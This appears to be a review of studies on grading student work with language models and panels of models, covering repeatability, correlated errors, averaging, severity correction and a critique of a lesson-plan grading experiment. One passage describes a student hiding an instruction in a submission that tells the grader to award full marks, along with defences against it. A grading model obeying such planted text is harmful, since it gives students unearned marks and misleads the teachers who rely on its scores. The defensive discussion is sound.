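Adding examples to the ordinary prompt raised its QWK by about 0.07, and so did adding evidence-centred instructions. Adding both raised it by 0.19 to 0.25, more than the sum of the separate gains. However, the ordinary prompt gave only a score with each example, while the evidence-centred version also explained how the rubric led to that score. Much of the extra gain may come from these explanations, which a teacher could add to any prompt. Xiong and colleagues didn't test an ordinary prompt with explained examples. Even the best result was below the agreement between the two trained human raters, whose QWKs were 0.94 to 0.96.

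Examples can also reduce agreement between graders. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), four people and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored physics exams. The intraclass correlation for all five graders was 0.90 to 0.92 when GPT-4o saw no example and 0.78 to 0.92 when it saw one. A single example shows only one way to earn one score, whereas the examples used by Xiong and colleagues covered every level.

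The ordinary step-by-step prompt told the model to assess clarity, development, organisation and language before scoring. This prompt produced the worst results in every grade, and the model gave 59% of the stories a 2, compared with 20% for the human graders. Built-in reasoning, which newer models do before they reply, worked better in Frohn's experiment. GPT-5.4's agreement with people rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 with a little, then levelled off. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.79 at every reasoning setting, and the two smallest GPT-5.4 models did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

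None of these figures can be assumed to hold for another assignment. GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.89 in the best case above, but only 0.30 when Kucia and colleagues gave it full descriptions for the ASAP essays.

### Direct scores or comparisons between pairs

A model can also read two essays at a time and choose the better one, which may be easier than deciding whether a single essay deserves a 3 or a 4. Many such choices produce a ranking. There are 595 possible pairs for just 35 lesson plans, but a designer can use a sample of them. A ranking doesn't show which plans meet the standard for a pass, so someone must add plans with known grades to set the levels.

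Dev and colleagues left out pairwise comparison because it needs a second response and gives less detail than a rubric score, so their test can't show whether it is more accurate. They also list sensitivity to presentation order among the known biases of model graders. A careful design would therefore show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

### How often regrading changes a score

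*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested repeatability on a 20-mark computer graphics midterm at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Students handwrote their answers in a mix of Arabic and English. Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models open files and carry out long tasks, graded 60 papers using Claude Opus 4.6. It divided nearly all of them among ten copies of the model, each working separately with the same marking scheme.

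A week later, AlGhamdi had Claude Code regrade 15 of the papers in a fresh session with identical instructions and settings.

| Question type | Scores compared | Unchanged | Average change, in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75 | 72 | 0.04 |
| Short written answer | 60 | 46 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 15 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Analysis | 90 | 74 | 0.06 |
| Evaluation | 60 | 50 | 0.08 |

Of the 300 scores, 53 (18%) changed. Scores on the drawing question were the least stable, but it was worth three marks, so they could change by more than scores on the other questions. Students' totals changed by 0.78 marks on average and by 2 at most, and the intraclass correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.96.

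No student crossed a grade boundary, but that may be partly luck. Claude Code had flagged 46 of the 60 papers for review, mainly because their totals were within two marks of a boundary.

Hajizada and colleagues had each of four models grade 23 students' notebooks five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at a temperature of 0, gave 15 students the same total every time, and no student's total varied by more than 1 point. GPT-5 gave only 3 students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by 5 points. Hajizada and colleagues attribute the difference to temperature, but the models differ in other ways. In Frohn's experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were very consistent even at a temperature of 1, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated calls.

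Frohn's yes-or-no criteria are also an easier test of consistency than a notebook's total score. If each of 20 question scores independently has a 5% chance of changing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will change.

These results are clearly better than those of early chatbots. AlGhamdi cites a study by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed the letter grade in 40% to 45% of repeated gradings.

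### Consistent but wrong

In two runs, Claude Code graded 15 papers an average of 1.18 and 1.37 marks higher than AlGhamdi did. AlGhamdi was the only human grader, so the gap may partly reflect how strictly one teacher grades. A teacher who checked the system only by running it twice would not have found the gap.

Averaging repeated calls doesn't remove this kind of error. If a model's scores are off by a constant $b$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of an average of $k$ calls is

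$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

With a constant error of 1.3 marks and a random error of 0.7, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 1.48 marks for one call and 1.35 for the average of four. Averaging more calls cannot bring it below 1.3. In Frohn's experiment, a majority vote of seven calls improved agreement with people by at most 0.02 over a single call.

Teachers cannot always correct such errors by subtracting a constant. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly marked 60 essays at a temperature of 0. Its rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.85 with one another, but only about 0.1 with the human ranking. The model applied a fairly stable standard that was almost unrelated to the human graders' standard. The gap between a model's consistency and its agreement with humans can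 be narrower. In *iRULER* (2026), GPT-4.1's five scores for language use had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92, and their average had a QWK of 0.66 with experts.

A model can misread what an answer shows in the same way every time. One of AlGhamdi's questions asked what the shades of grey in a texture map mean. A student described how the maps looked but not how the software uses the values, and Claude Code gave credit for the right vocabulary. AlGhamdi overruled five such scores on three papers.

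### Faults that a shared prompt passes to the whole panel

Panel members that receive the same prompt share its faults. If the prompt leaves out the text that students read, no model can reliably tell a student's own ideas from those copied from the text. If the reference answer allows only one method, all the models may penalise a valid alternative. A badly chosen example can bias all their scores in the same direction, and scoring all the criteria in one call exposes each model to the halo effect.

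The prompt includes the student's text, so a student can hide an instruction there to award full marks. Hajizada and colleagues remove invisible characters from submissions and clearly mark where the student's text begins and ends. Without such defences, one hidden instruction could influence several models at once.

Sunkavalli had 11 models score four sets of American school essays using the same prompts, and every model scored every set lower than the trained raters did. On average, the most lenient model scored 12% of the scale below the raters and the harshest 31% below, while the two human raters differed by about 1%. A panel averaging all 11 models would have scored the essays about 19% of the scale below the raters, or roughly one point on a scale from 1 to 6. Because all the models received the same prompts, the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from the models'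 own severity.

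## Choosing the models and averaging their scores

Averaging several models' scores reduces the errors that differ between models, but not the errors they all make. How much a panel improves on a single model therefore depends largely on how correlated its members' errors are.

### What averaging can do

Suppose that $k$ models score the same lesson plan, that each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two models have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, then divides by $k^2$:

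$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Extra models shrink the second term in the brackets but not the first. Since the average of $n$ independent graders has variance $\sigma^2/n$, setting the two equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, three models are equivalent to 3 / 2 = 1.5 independent graders, and seven are equivalent to 7 / 4 = 1.75. Adding more models can never raise this number above $1/r$, which is 2 here.

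| Error correlation | Three models | Seven models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If seven models are each typically off by 0.8 of a point and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average score is typically off by 0.6 of a point, twice as much as if their errors were independent.

A shared offset is worse still. If every model scores $b$ points too low on top of its other errors, so does the average, and its expected squared error is

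$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

The number of models doesn't affect $b^2$. If the models have different offsets, the offset of their average score is the mean of those offsets, so a harsh model and a lenient one can partly cancel out. This didn't happen in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, where all seven current models graded more harshly than the teaching assistants.

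### How closely different models' errors are correlated

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Whether two models came from the same company made only a small difference. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions. The errors of two typical models from different companies, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65.

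*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI-written replies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of real events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group.

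| Task | Models | Error correlation | Worth in independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| AI replies (Hossain and colleagues) | 5 small open models, with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| AI replies (Hossain and colleagues) | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Résumés (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | About 0.65 | About 1.5 |
| Forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

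For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters, which is more than Kohli's first five models provide.

Part of the correlation could come from the human scores. If the person who supplied the reference score made a mistake, every model that scored the work correctly appears to be wrong in the same direction. With $\tau^2$ as the variance of the human's own error, the correlation that a researcher measures is

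$$r_{\text{measured}} = \frac{r\sigma^2 + \tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the human is as error-prone as each model, completely independent models will seem to have an error correlation of 0.5. This effect may have inflated the résumé figure, since people disagree about who suits a job. It matters much less for Kohli's figure, because the majority view of 100 people is very stable.

Difficult cases could also make independent graders fail together. Kohli simulated models that found the same cases hard but otherwise made independent errors. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real panel. Difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13% with a finer measure of difficulty. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of cases.

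A similar pattern appeared in a task closer to grading. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose why school students had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring. Possible causes included choosing the wrong operation, a slip in the working and a gap in understanding, and the models could also answer that there was too little evidence. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the agreed human diagnosis. The models tended to diagnose gaps in understanding where the human experts did not. Before the experts discussed their differences, their agreement with each other was 0.59, so each model matched the agreed diagnosis about as well as the experts had matched each other. But a teacher who judged the models' accuracy by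 how well they agreed with each other would have overestimated it.

### Strict and lenient models on programming assignments

Jukiewicz made the broadest comparison of models on student work. Eighteen models, all available in August 2025, graded 6,081 answers from four years of an introductory programming course in Poland. Each answer could get 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompt told the models to solve the problem themselves before grading and not to penalise students for using techniques the course hadn't yet covered.

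Every model was stricter than the teachers, who gave full marks to 63% of the answers. The teachers' average grade was 0.73, while the 18 models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.61. A panel averaging all 18 would have had an average grade of 0.44, further from the teachers' average than the most lenient model's was. The table shows six of the models, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) that count differences in severity as disagreement.

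| Model | Average grade | ICC with teachers | ICC with the models' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed most closely with the teachers, but it was also the second furthest from the majority, after GPT-4.1 nano. Dropping the two models that disagreed most with the rest would have removed both the best model and the worst.

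Models that gave lower average grades almost always had lower ICCs with the teachers, so the ICCs may reflect leniency as much as judgement. This would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than the more capable Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-4o better than GPT-5. Correcting for each model's severity first could have changed the ranking.

Jukiewicz also grouped the models by how similarly they ranked the answers. The six clusters were the GPT-5 models, most of the GPT-4 models, the Gemini models, the DeepSeek models, the two larger Claude models, and two outliers (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 nano). Rank correlations were 0.80 to 0.89 among the three GPT-5 models, but as low as 0.55 between some other pairs. Three GPT-5 models would therefore add less to a panel than one model from each of three clusters.

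The clusters don't neatly separate strict models from lenient ones. All three models in the GPT-5 cluster gave more zeros than full marks, according to the grade counts, although Jukiewicz describes the cluster as giving mainly full marks. Models from the same company can also use the scale very differently. GPT-4o mini gave half marks to 51% of the answers, and GPT-5 nano to 9%.

### Which models to include

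The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ assumes that all the models are equally good. If they aren't, adding a model can make the average worse. Suppose the better of two models has a typical error of $\sigma$ and the other has a typical error of $q\sigma$. Their average beats the better model only if

$$q < \sqrt{3+r^2} - r$$

If two models' errors are independent, the equal average of their scores is more accurate than the first model's scores alone as long as the second model's typical error is no more than about 73% larger than the first's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to about 30%.

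This helps to explain why panels are sometimes less accurate than their best member. On Kohli's first set of sentences, the nine-model vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best model 71.8%, but on two other sets the best model was more accurate than the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

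However, a designer has to know in advance which model is best, and the best model changes with the task. Qwen3-32B did best on Kohli's first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Corsi and colleagues found no model or prompt that was best at every university. A panel is a reasonable hedge for a teacher who has no human-graded work to use in choosing a model.

*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) compares 23 sets of model scores for research quality with reference scores for individual articles. In every field, the simple mean of the sets ranked the articles better than the best single set did. The advantage was less clear when the reference was the average score of the author's department. Averaging may have done better here than in the voting studies because a mean keeps differences of degree, which a vote on right and wrong answers loses. Differences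 in severity between models also don't distort the ranking if every model scores every article.

Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent without necessarily making it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%, partly because the leading models were much less accurate there.

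If students may have written their work with AI, using models from several companies offers some protection against a model overscoring its own work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, models scored their own projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did. When seven models' scores are averaged, one such inflated score raises the result by about 1.3 points.

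### Mean, median and majority vote

The three simplest ways to combine the models' scores are the majority vote, the median and the mean. None of them requires human grades, although a teacher would still want some to check the results. The three can give different answers. If seven models score a plan's critical reflection at 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the majority vote (strictly, the most common score) is 2, the median is 3 and the mean is 2.86.

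The mean uses all the information in the scores, but one absurd score can distort it. If six models give a 4 and one misreads the file and gives a 1, the mean is 3.57 and the median is still 4. The median therefore suits a panel whose models occasionally give erratic scores. A majority vote suits yes-or-no criteria, where it is the same as the median for an odd number of models. On a longer scale, a majority vote ignores the order of the levels, so it treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 1 and a 4.

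Averaging also pulls scores towards the middle, because a plan gets a 4 only if every model gives it a 4. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and any two models' scores correlate at 0.6, the average of seven models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.81 points. The panel's average will show more central tendency than any single model's scores unless someone rescales the results. Averaging several human graders' scores has the same effect.

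More elaborate voting rules estimate how reliable each grader is. The Dawid–Skene method estimates this from how often the graders agree, without using human grades. It assumes that their errors are independent, so if most of the panel makes the same mistake, it counts the majority as reliable and the dissenter as unreliable. In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the right answers.

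Hossain and colleagues instead used 100 human-labelled examples to choose among four voting rules for each new dataset. This led them to choose a plain majority vote for all eight datasets of factual claims.

### Correcting severity

A severity correction subtracts from each of a model's marks the mean signed difference (model minus human) on a sample that both have graded. It needs relatively little human grading. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 marks out of 100, a sample of 25 assignments estimates the model's severity with a standard error of 2 marks, and a sample of 100 reduces that to 1 mark.

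If every model grades every assignment and the panel takes the mean, one correction to that mean is enough, because the models' individual offsets add up to a constant. Correcting each model separately matters more when the panel uses a median or a majority vote, when some of a model's scores are missing, or when a teacher wants to use disagreement within the panel as a warning. Without any human grades, a designer can still shift the models' scores to a common average, which removes the differences in severity between models but not the offset they share.

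Adding the same constant to every score doesn't work across the whole scale. Adding 0.29 to the average of Jukiewicz's 18 models would match the teachers' overall average, but an answer that already had full marks would get 1.29 out of 1. A correction based on one group of students may also be wrong for another. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), the two Gemini models graded ninth-grade essays more harshly than the human graders did, but not twelfth-grade essays. It is safer to collect a new sample of human grades for each assignment than to reuse an old correction.

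### Weights fitted to human grades

A regression can correct severity, stretch the scale and give better models more weight, all at once. Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *JorGPT*, tried this at Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. Instructors had graded 672 short programs written in C, and six models graded them against the same five-part rubric. The final formula, on a scale from 0 to 10, used three of the models:

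$$\text{grade} = 0.309 + 0.355\,\text{DeepSeek} + 0.102\,\text{GPT-4o} + 0.536\,\text{o3-mini}$$

If DeepSeek gives a program 6, GPT-4o gives it 7 and o3-mini gives it 5, the formula gives 5.8 and a plain average gives 6.

The combined formula had a mean absolute error of 0.46 on the 547 programs used to fit its weights. A regression on o3-mini alone, the best single model, had an error of 0.54, so combining the models reduced the error by about 16%. On 125 held-out programs, the combined formula's error rose to 0.54. The researchers didn't compare it with o3-mini or a plain average on those programs, so it is unclear how much the fitted weights helped.

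Overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise. Fitting $p$ numbers to $n$ assignments makes the squared error on new work larger than on the fitted work by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1+p/n}{1-p/n}$$

The increase is only 1.5% with four numbers and 547 programs, though it would be 22% with 40 programs. A few very large errors are a more likely explanation, because Cisneros-González and colleagues report that 90% of the held-out grades were within half a point of the instructor's. For the average error to be 0.54 points, the remaining 10% must have been off by at least 0.9 points on average, and probably by much more. In most of those cases, the formula failed a student the instructor had passed.

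At the researchers' estimate of 30 minutes a program, grading the 547 programs by hand would take about 270 hours. That much work makes sense only if the weights can be reused, and changing the rubric or replacing a model may invalidate them. For a course with a few dozen human-graded assignments, a plain mean with a severity correction is more sensible. The study of journal articles supports this choice, since fitted weights did only slightly better there than simple averages, and did much worse in some tests on held-out articles.

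| Rule | Human-graded work needed |
|---|---|
| Mean, median or majority vote | None, apart from a sample for checking |
| Aligning the models' severity with one another | None |
| Aligning severity with human graders | About 25 to 100 assignments |
| Fitted weights | Preferably several hundred, plus a separate set for testing |

### Several models or several calls

Calling one model several times is simpler than running a panel, and the same formula applies, with $r$ as the correlation between the errors of different calls. That correlation is usually high because a model tends to repeat its misreadings. If it is 0.9, seven calls are equivalent to about 1.1 independent graders, compared with 1.75 for seven equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

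Averaging repeated scores from the same model to reduce random errors is sometimes worth doing. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, three gradings of the same project by the same model differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. But in one case in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), on software engineering assignments, averaging GPT's attempts gave a worse result than any single attempt.

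Even retraining a model doesn't make it very different. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in their random starting point. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second version to the panel was worth only 0.11 of an extra grader.

### Choosing the best model for each criterion

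A panel can also give each criterion to whichever model grades it best. Baumartz and colleagues call this an ensemble, but they didn't average the models' scores or take a vote.

They used 631 German answers to eight tasks. Economics and social science students wrote about subjects such as pilots' pay and where to relocate a startup, and medicine and physics students wrote about cases such as a toddler's ear infection and breathing trouble on Mount Everest. Before answering, the students searched online for evidence. The results cover 103 criteria. The models scored 95 of these, and the other eight were overall scores, one for each task, calculated from the models' scores.

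To protect data, Baumartz and colleagues used 15 open-weight models, which a university can run on its own computers. They combined these with different prompts to make 523 configurations, counting each task separately, or about 50 for a typical task. The simplest prompts had the model give all the scores at once. Others had it take the criteria one by one, added statistics about the text, included a transcript of the raters' training, or used wording improved by Claude Opus 4.7.

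The main test replaced one human rater's scores with a configuration's scores and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the group. For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one replacement kept alpha the same or raised it, but only 15% of all replacements did so. Similarly, at least one configuration passed the alternative annotator test on 90 criteria.

A higher alpha can also reflect the person replaced more than the model. On the criterion about a clear conclusion on nudging, one rater's scores differed sharply from the others', and the humans' alpha was barely above chance. Replacing one of the raters with GPT-OSS 120B raised it to 0.47. Improvement was harder where humans already agreed well. On whether students had seriously attempted the wind park task, even the best replacement reduced alpha from 0.84 to 0.40.

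Baumartz and colleagues chose the best configurations on the same ratings they used to judge them, and describe no held-out answers. This favours configurations that did well by chance. Suppose 50 configurations would each lower alpha by 0.05 on average, but chance moves each result up or down by about 0.05. If these movements were independent, the best of the 50 would typically seem to raise alpha by 0.06. Real configurations resemble one another, which weakens the effect, but each had several chances to do well because it could replace any of the raters. Choosing configurations on half of the answers and testing them on the other half would have given a fairer estimate.

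The study therefore doesn't establish how much the ensemble adds over the best single model. In both subjects, Llama 3.3 70B was best or joint best more often than any other model, so a single model with well-chosen prompts might have achieved much of the same result. Small models trained specially on medicine or economics had no apparent advantage.

When Baumartz and colleagues replaced two human raters with models, alpha stayed the same or rose on 93 criteria, slightly more than when they replaced one. This is weak evidence that models can take over more of the grading, because with two models alpha also reflects how much the models agree with each other.

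## Merging the panel's answers with another model: the Trento experiment

A mean or a median uses the panel's scores and ignores its comments. Suppose six models give a lesson plan 4 points for its learning objectives, and the seventh gives it 2 because none of the objectives can be measured. The mean is 3.7 whether the seventh model is right or has misread the file. A merging model also reads the comments, so it might accept the objection and give a 2. But it might also accept a confident objection that is wrong. It follows no fixed rule, so nobody can recalculate its result from the scores.

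*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) distinguishes two versions of this method. In "Select", the merging model picks the best assessment in the pool as the final one. In "Conclude", it reads the whole pool and gives its own assessment. The Trento experiment used something close to "Conclude".

### The prompt and the merge

In Trento, 142 trainee teachers worked in groups to redesign 35 lesson plans, which three experts and seven models then graded. The models, all available in September 2024, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B. Agostini and colleagues ran the models through a program called big-AGI, then had GPT-4o combine their seven answers into an eighth assessment. They don't describe a rule for how GPT-4o should handle disagreements among the models.

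The prompt was in Italian, and a teacher without technical training could have written it. Among other things, it told each model to avoid personal opinions and to read the whole plan before grading it. It also told the models to make some allowance because the groups had only two hours, although they actually had two and a half.

The prompt contained a shortened version of the full rubric table. In the table, excellent objectives are "perfectly aligned with the chosen teaching architectures and strategies", but the prompt said only "perfectly aligned objectives". For critical reflection, the table's requirement that a group justify each choice in relation to the learning objectives became "clear justifications" in the prompt.

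The temperature was 0.2, which leaves a little randomness. To measure its effect, Agostini and colleagues had each model grade three randomly chosen plans three times, producing 45 criterion scores per model. Mistral Large's scores never changed. GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude were almost as consistent, with a single one-point change. Mixtral and Qwen2 each had five changes, and Llama had 19. The 45 scores include the 15 from the first round, so if the researchers counted changes from that round, 19 of Llama's 30 later scores differed. They suspect that the company hosting Llama may have caused this by running a compressed version of the model. They report no repeat test of the merge.

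### The agreement index

Agostini and colleagues measured closeness to the experts with an index of their own. For each criterion score, they took the gap between the grader's score and the average of the three experts' scores, then calculated

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average gap} + \text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{2}$$

A lower index means closer agreement, and 0 would be a perfect match. Including the standard deviation penalises graders whose gaps vary a lot from one score to the next.

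The index can give the same score to two quite different models. Figures in an earlier pilot show that the gaps have no plus or minus sign, so a model that is always wrong by exactly one point has an average gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, which gives an index of 0.5. A model that is exactly right half the time and one point out the other half has an average gap and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its index is also 0.5. Most teachers would much prefer the model that is right half the time.

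| Grader | Index |
|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 0.39 |
| Expert 2 | 0.41 |
| Expert 1 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.47 |
| **Merge by GPT-4o** | **0.49** |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.72 |

The seven models' average index was 0.54, so the merge did better than a typical panel member. It did slightly worse than Claude and GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was closer to the experts on its own than after reading the other six models' answers. But Agostini and colleagues give no margins of error, and with only 175 scores per grader, differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Llama, the least consistent model in the repeat test, scored about the same as Mistral Large, the most consistent.

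### The experts' advantage

All three experts look better than every model in the table, but the comparison is unfair because the experts' average includes each expert's own score. Leaving that score out makes an expert's gaps 1.5 times as large, as the earlier section on measuring agreement showed. The average gap and its standard deviation both grow by this factor, so the index does too, and the experts' figures become 0.59, 0.62 and 0.68.

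A fair comparison would measure the models against the same pairs of experts, whose averages are less stable. That would probably raise GPT-4o's index to about 0.51 and the merge's to about 0.53, if the experts' errors were independent and similar in size. Both would still be closer to the experts than the experts were to one another. Only Qwen2, at about 0.75, would be clearly worse than all three experts. Baumartz and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing one rater with a model and comparing both with the same remaining raters.

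Agostini and colleagues concluded that none of the models was ready to grade alone, but that GPT-4o, Claude and, with some caution, Qwen2 could support a teacher. The corrected figures are more favourable to the models than this conclusion, but they don't show that the models could tell good plans from bad ones. Averaging pulls the experts' scores towards the middle of the scale, so a cautious grader who rarely gives a 1 or a 4 will often be close to the experts' average, while an expert who uses the whole scale will sometimes be far from it.

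### The 2024 pilot

The pilot, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Assessing Students' Written Products?* (Agostini, 2024), tested models from November 2023 on 21 lesson plans by 88 trainee support teachers, using a rubric of five criteria scored from 0 to 4. Google Bard showed this caution in an extreme form, giving a 3 for 93% of its scores and a 2 for the rest. Agostini dropped it before calculating any index, so there is no figure for how well a grader that hardly varies its scores would have done.

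The pilot had only two experts and no merging step, but it compared the experts directly with each other, which avoids the problem in the later study. The table gives the average gaps in points.

| Grader | Gap from expert A | Gap from expert B |
|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Claude 2 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
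| Copilot | 1.16 | 0.90 |

Expert B was closer to expert A than any model was, but four of the five models were closer to expert B than expert A was. So even with models from 2023, the result depended on which expert was the reference. This fits the later study's corrected figures better than its published ones.

The pilot's overall index can't be compared with the later one, because Agostini standardised the average gaps before adding the standard deviation. Some of the results are negative.

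### Where the merge gained and lost

The results for each criterion reveal more about the merge than its overall index does.

| Criterion | GPT-4o alone | Merge | Average of the seven models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms of instruction | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | Qwen2, 0.39 |
| Teaching strategies | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | Qwen2, 0.40 |
| Learning objectives | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.56 | GPT-4o and Claude, 0.43 |
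| Plan of activities | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.39 | Qwen2, 0.33 |
| Critical reflection | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.65 | GPT-4o, 0.41 |

On four criteria, GPT-4o agreed with the experts slightly more after reading the panel's answers than before, and on objectives and the plan of activities, the merged answers agreed with the experts more than any individual model's did. On critical reflection, they agreed far less than GPT-4o's answers alone. Without that criterion, the merge would have had the lowest average index, narrowly ahead of Mistral Large.

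GPT-4o had graded critical reflection better than any other model, but it seems to have lost some of that advantage by using weaker models' answers. The most likely causes are Qwen2 and Mistral Large, whose indices for this criterion were 1.24 and 0.80. Confirming this would require the individual scores, since the indices don't show in which direction each model was wrong.

Agostini and colleagues give two different explanations for Qwen2's poor overall result. In their results, they name critical reflection as its main problem. In their discussion, they write that Qwen2 would have been by far the best model if it weren't for learning objectives. They say this holds for the index too, but their own figures contradict that. Qwen2's index for learning objectives was 0.70, barely worse than Mixtral's 0.68, while its 1.24 for critical reflection was the worst of any model on any criterion.

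They also suggest that the prompt may have lacked the context needed to judge objectives. The shortened rubric makes this plausible, but GPT-4o and Claude used the same prompt, and objectives were one of their better criteria.

### Five points and a correlation

The case against objectives rests mainly on correlations. Agostini and colleagues averaged each grader's scores for each criterion over all 35 plans, giving five averages per grader. They then correlated each model's five averages with the experts'.

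| Model | Correlation | Without objectives | Without critical reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Merge by GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.06 | 0.88 | −0.77 |

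These correlations show whether a model and the experts found the class as a whole strong and weak on the same criteria. They don't measure agreement on individual plans, because randomly shuffling a model's grades among the 35 groups would not change its correlation.

Five points are also far too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard method, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 from five points is about −0.16 to 0.99, and for the merge's 0.58 it is −0.62 to 0.97. Agostini and colleagues describe Mistral Large and Qwen2 as significantly correlated with the experts after removing objectives. With only four points left, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

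Qwen2's correlation with the experts falls from 0.88 to −0.77 when critical reflection is left out, which shows how much the result depends on one criterion. This also helps explain the confusion over which criterion was to blame. Because including critical reflection raised the correlation, Qwen2 and the experts must have both scored it high or both scored it low relative to their other averages. That raises a correlation even if the two scores are more than a point apart.

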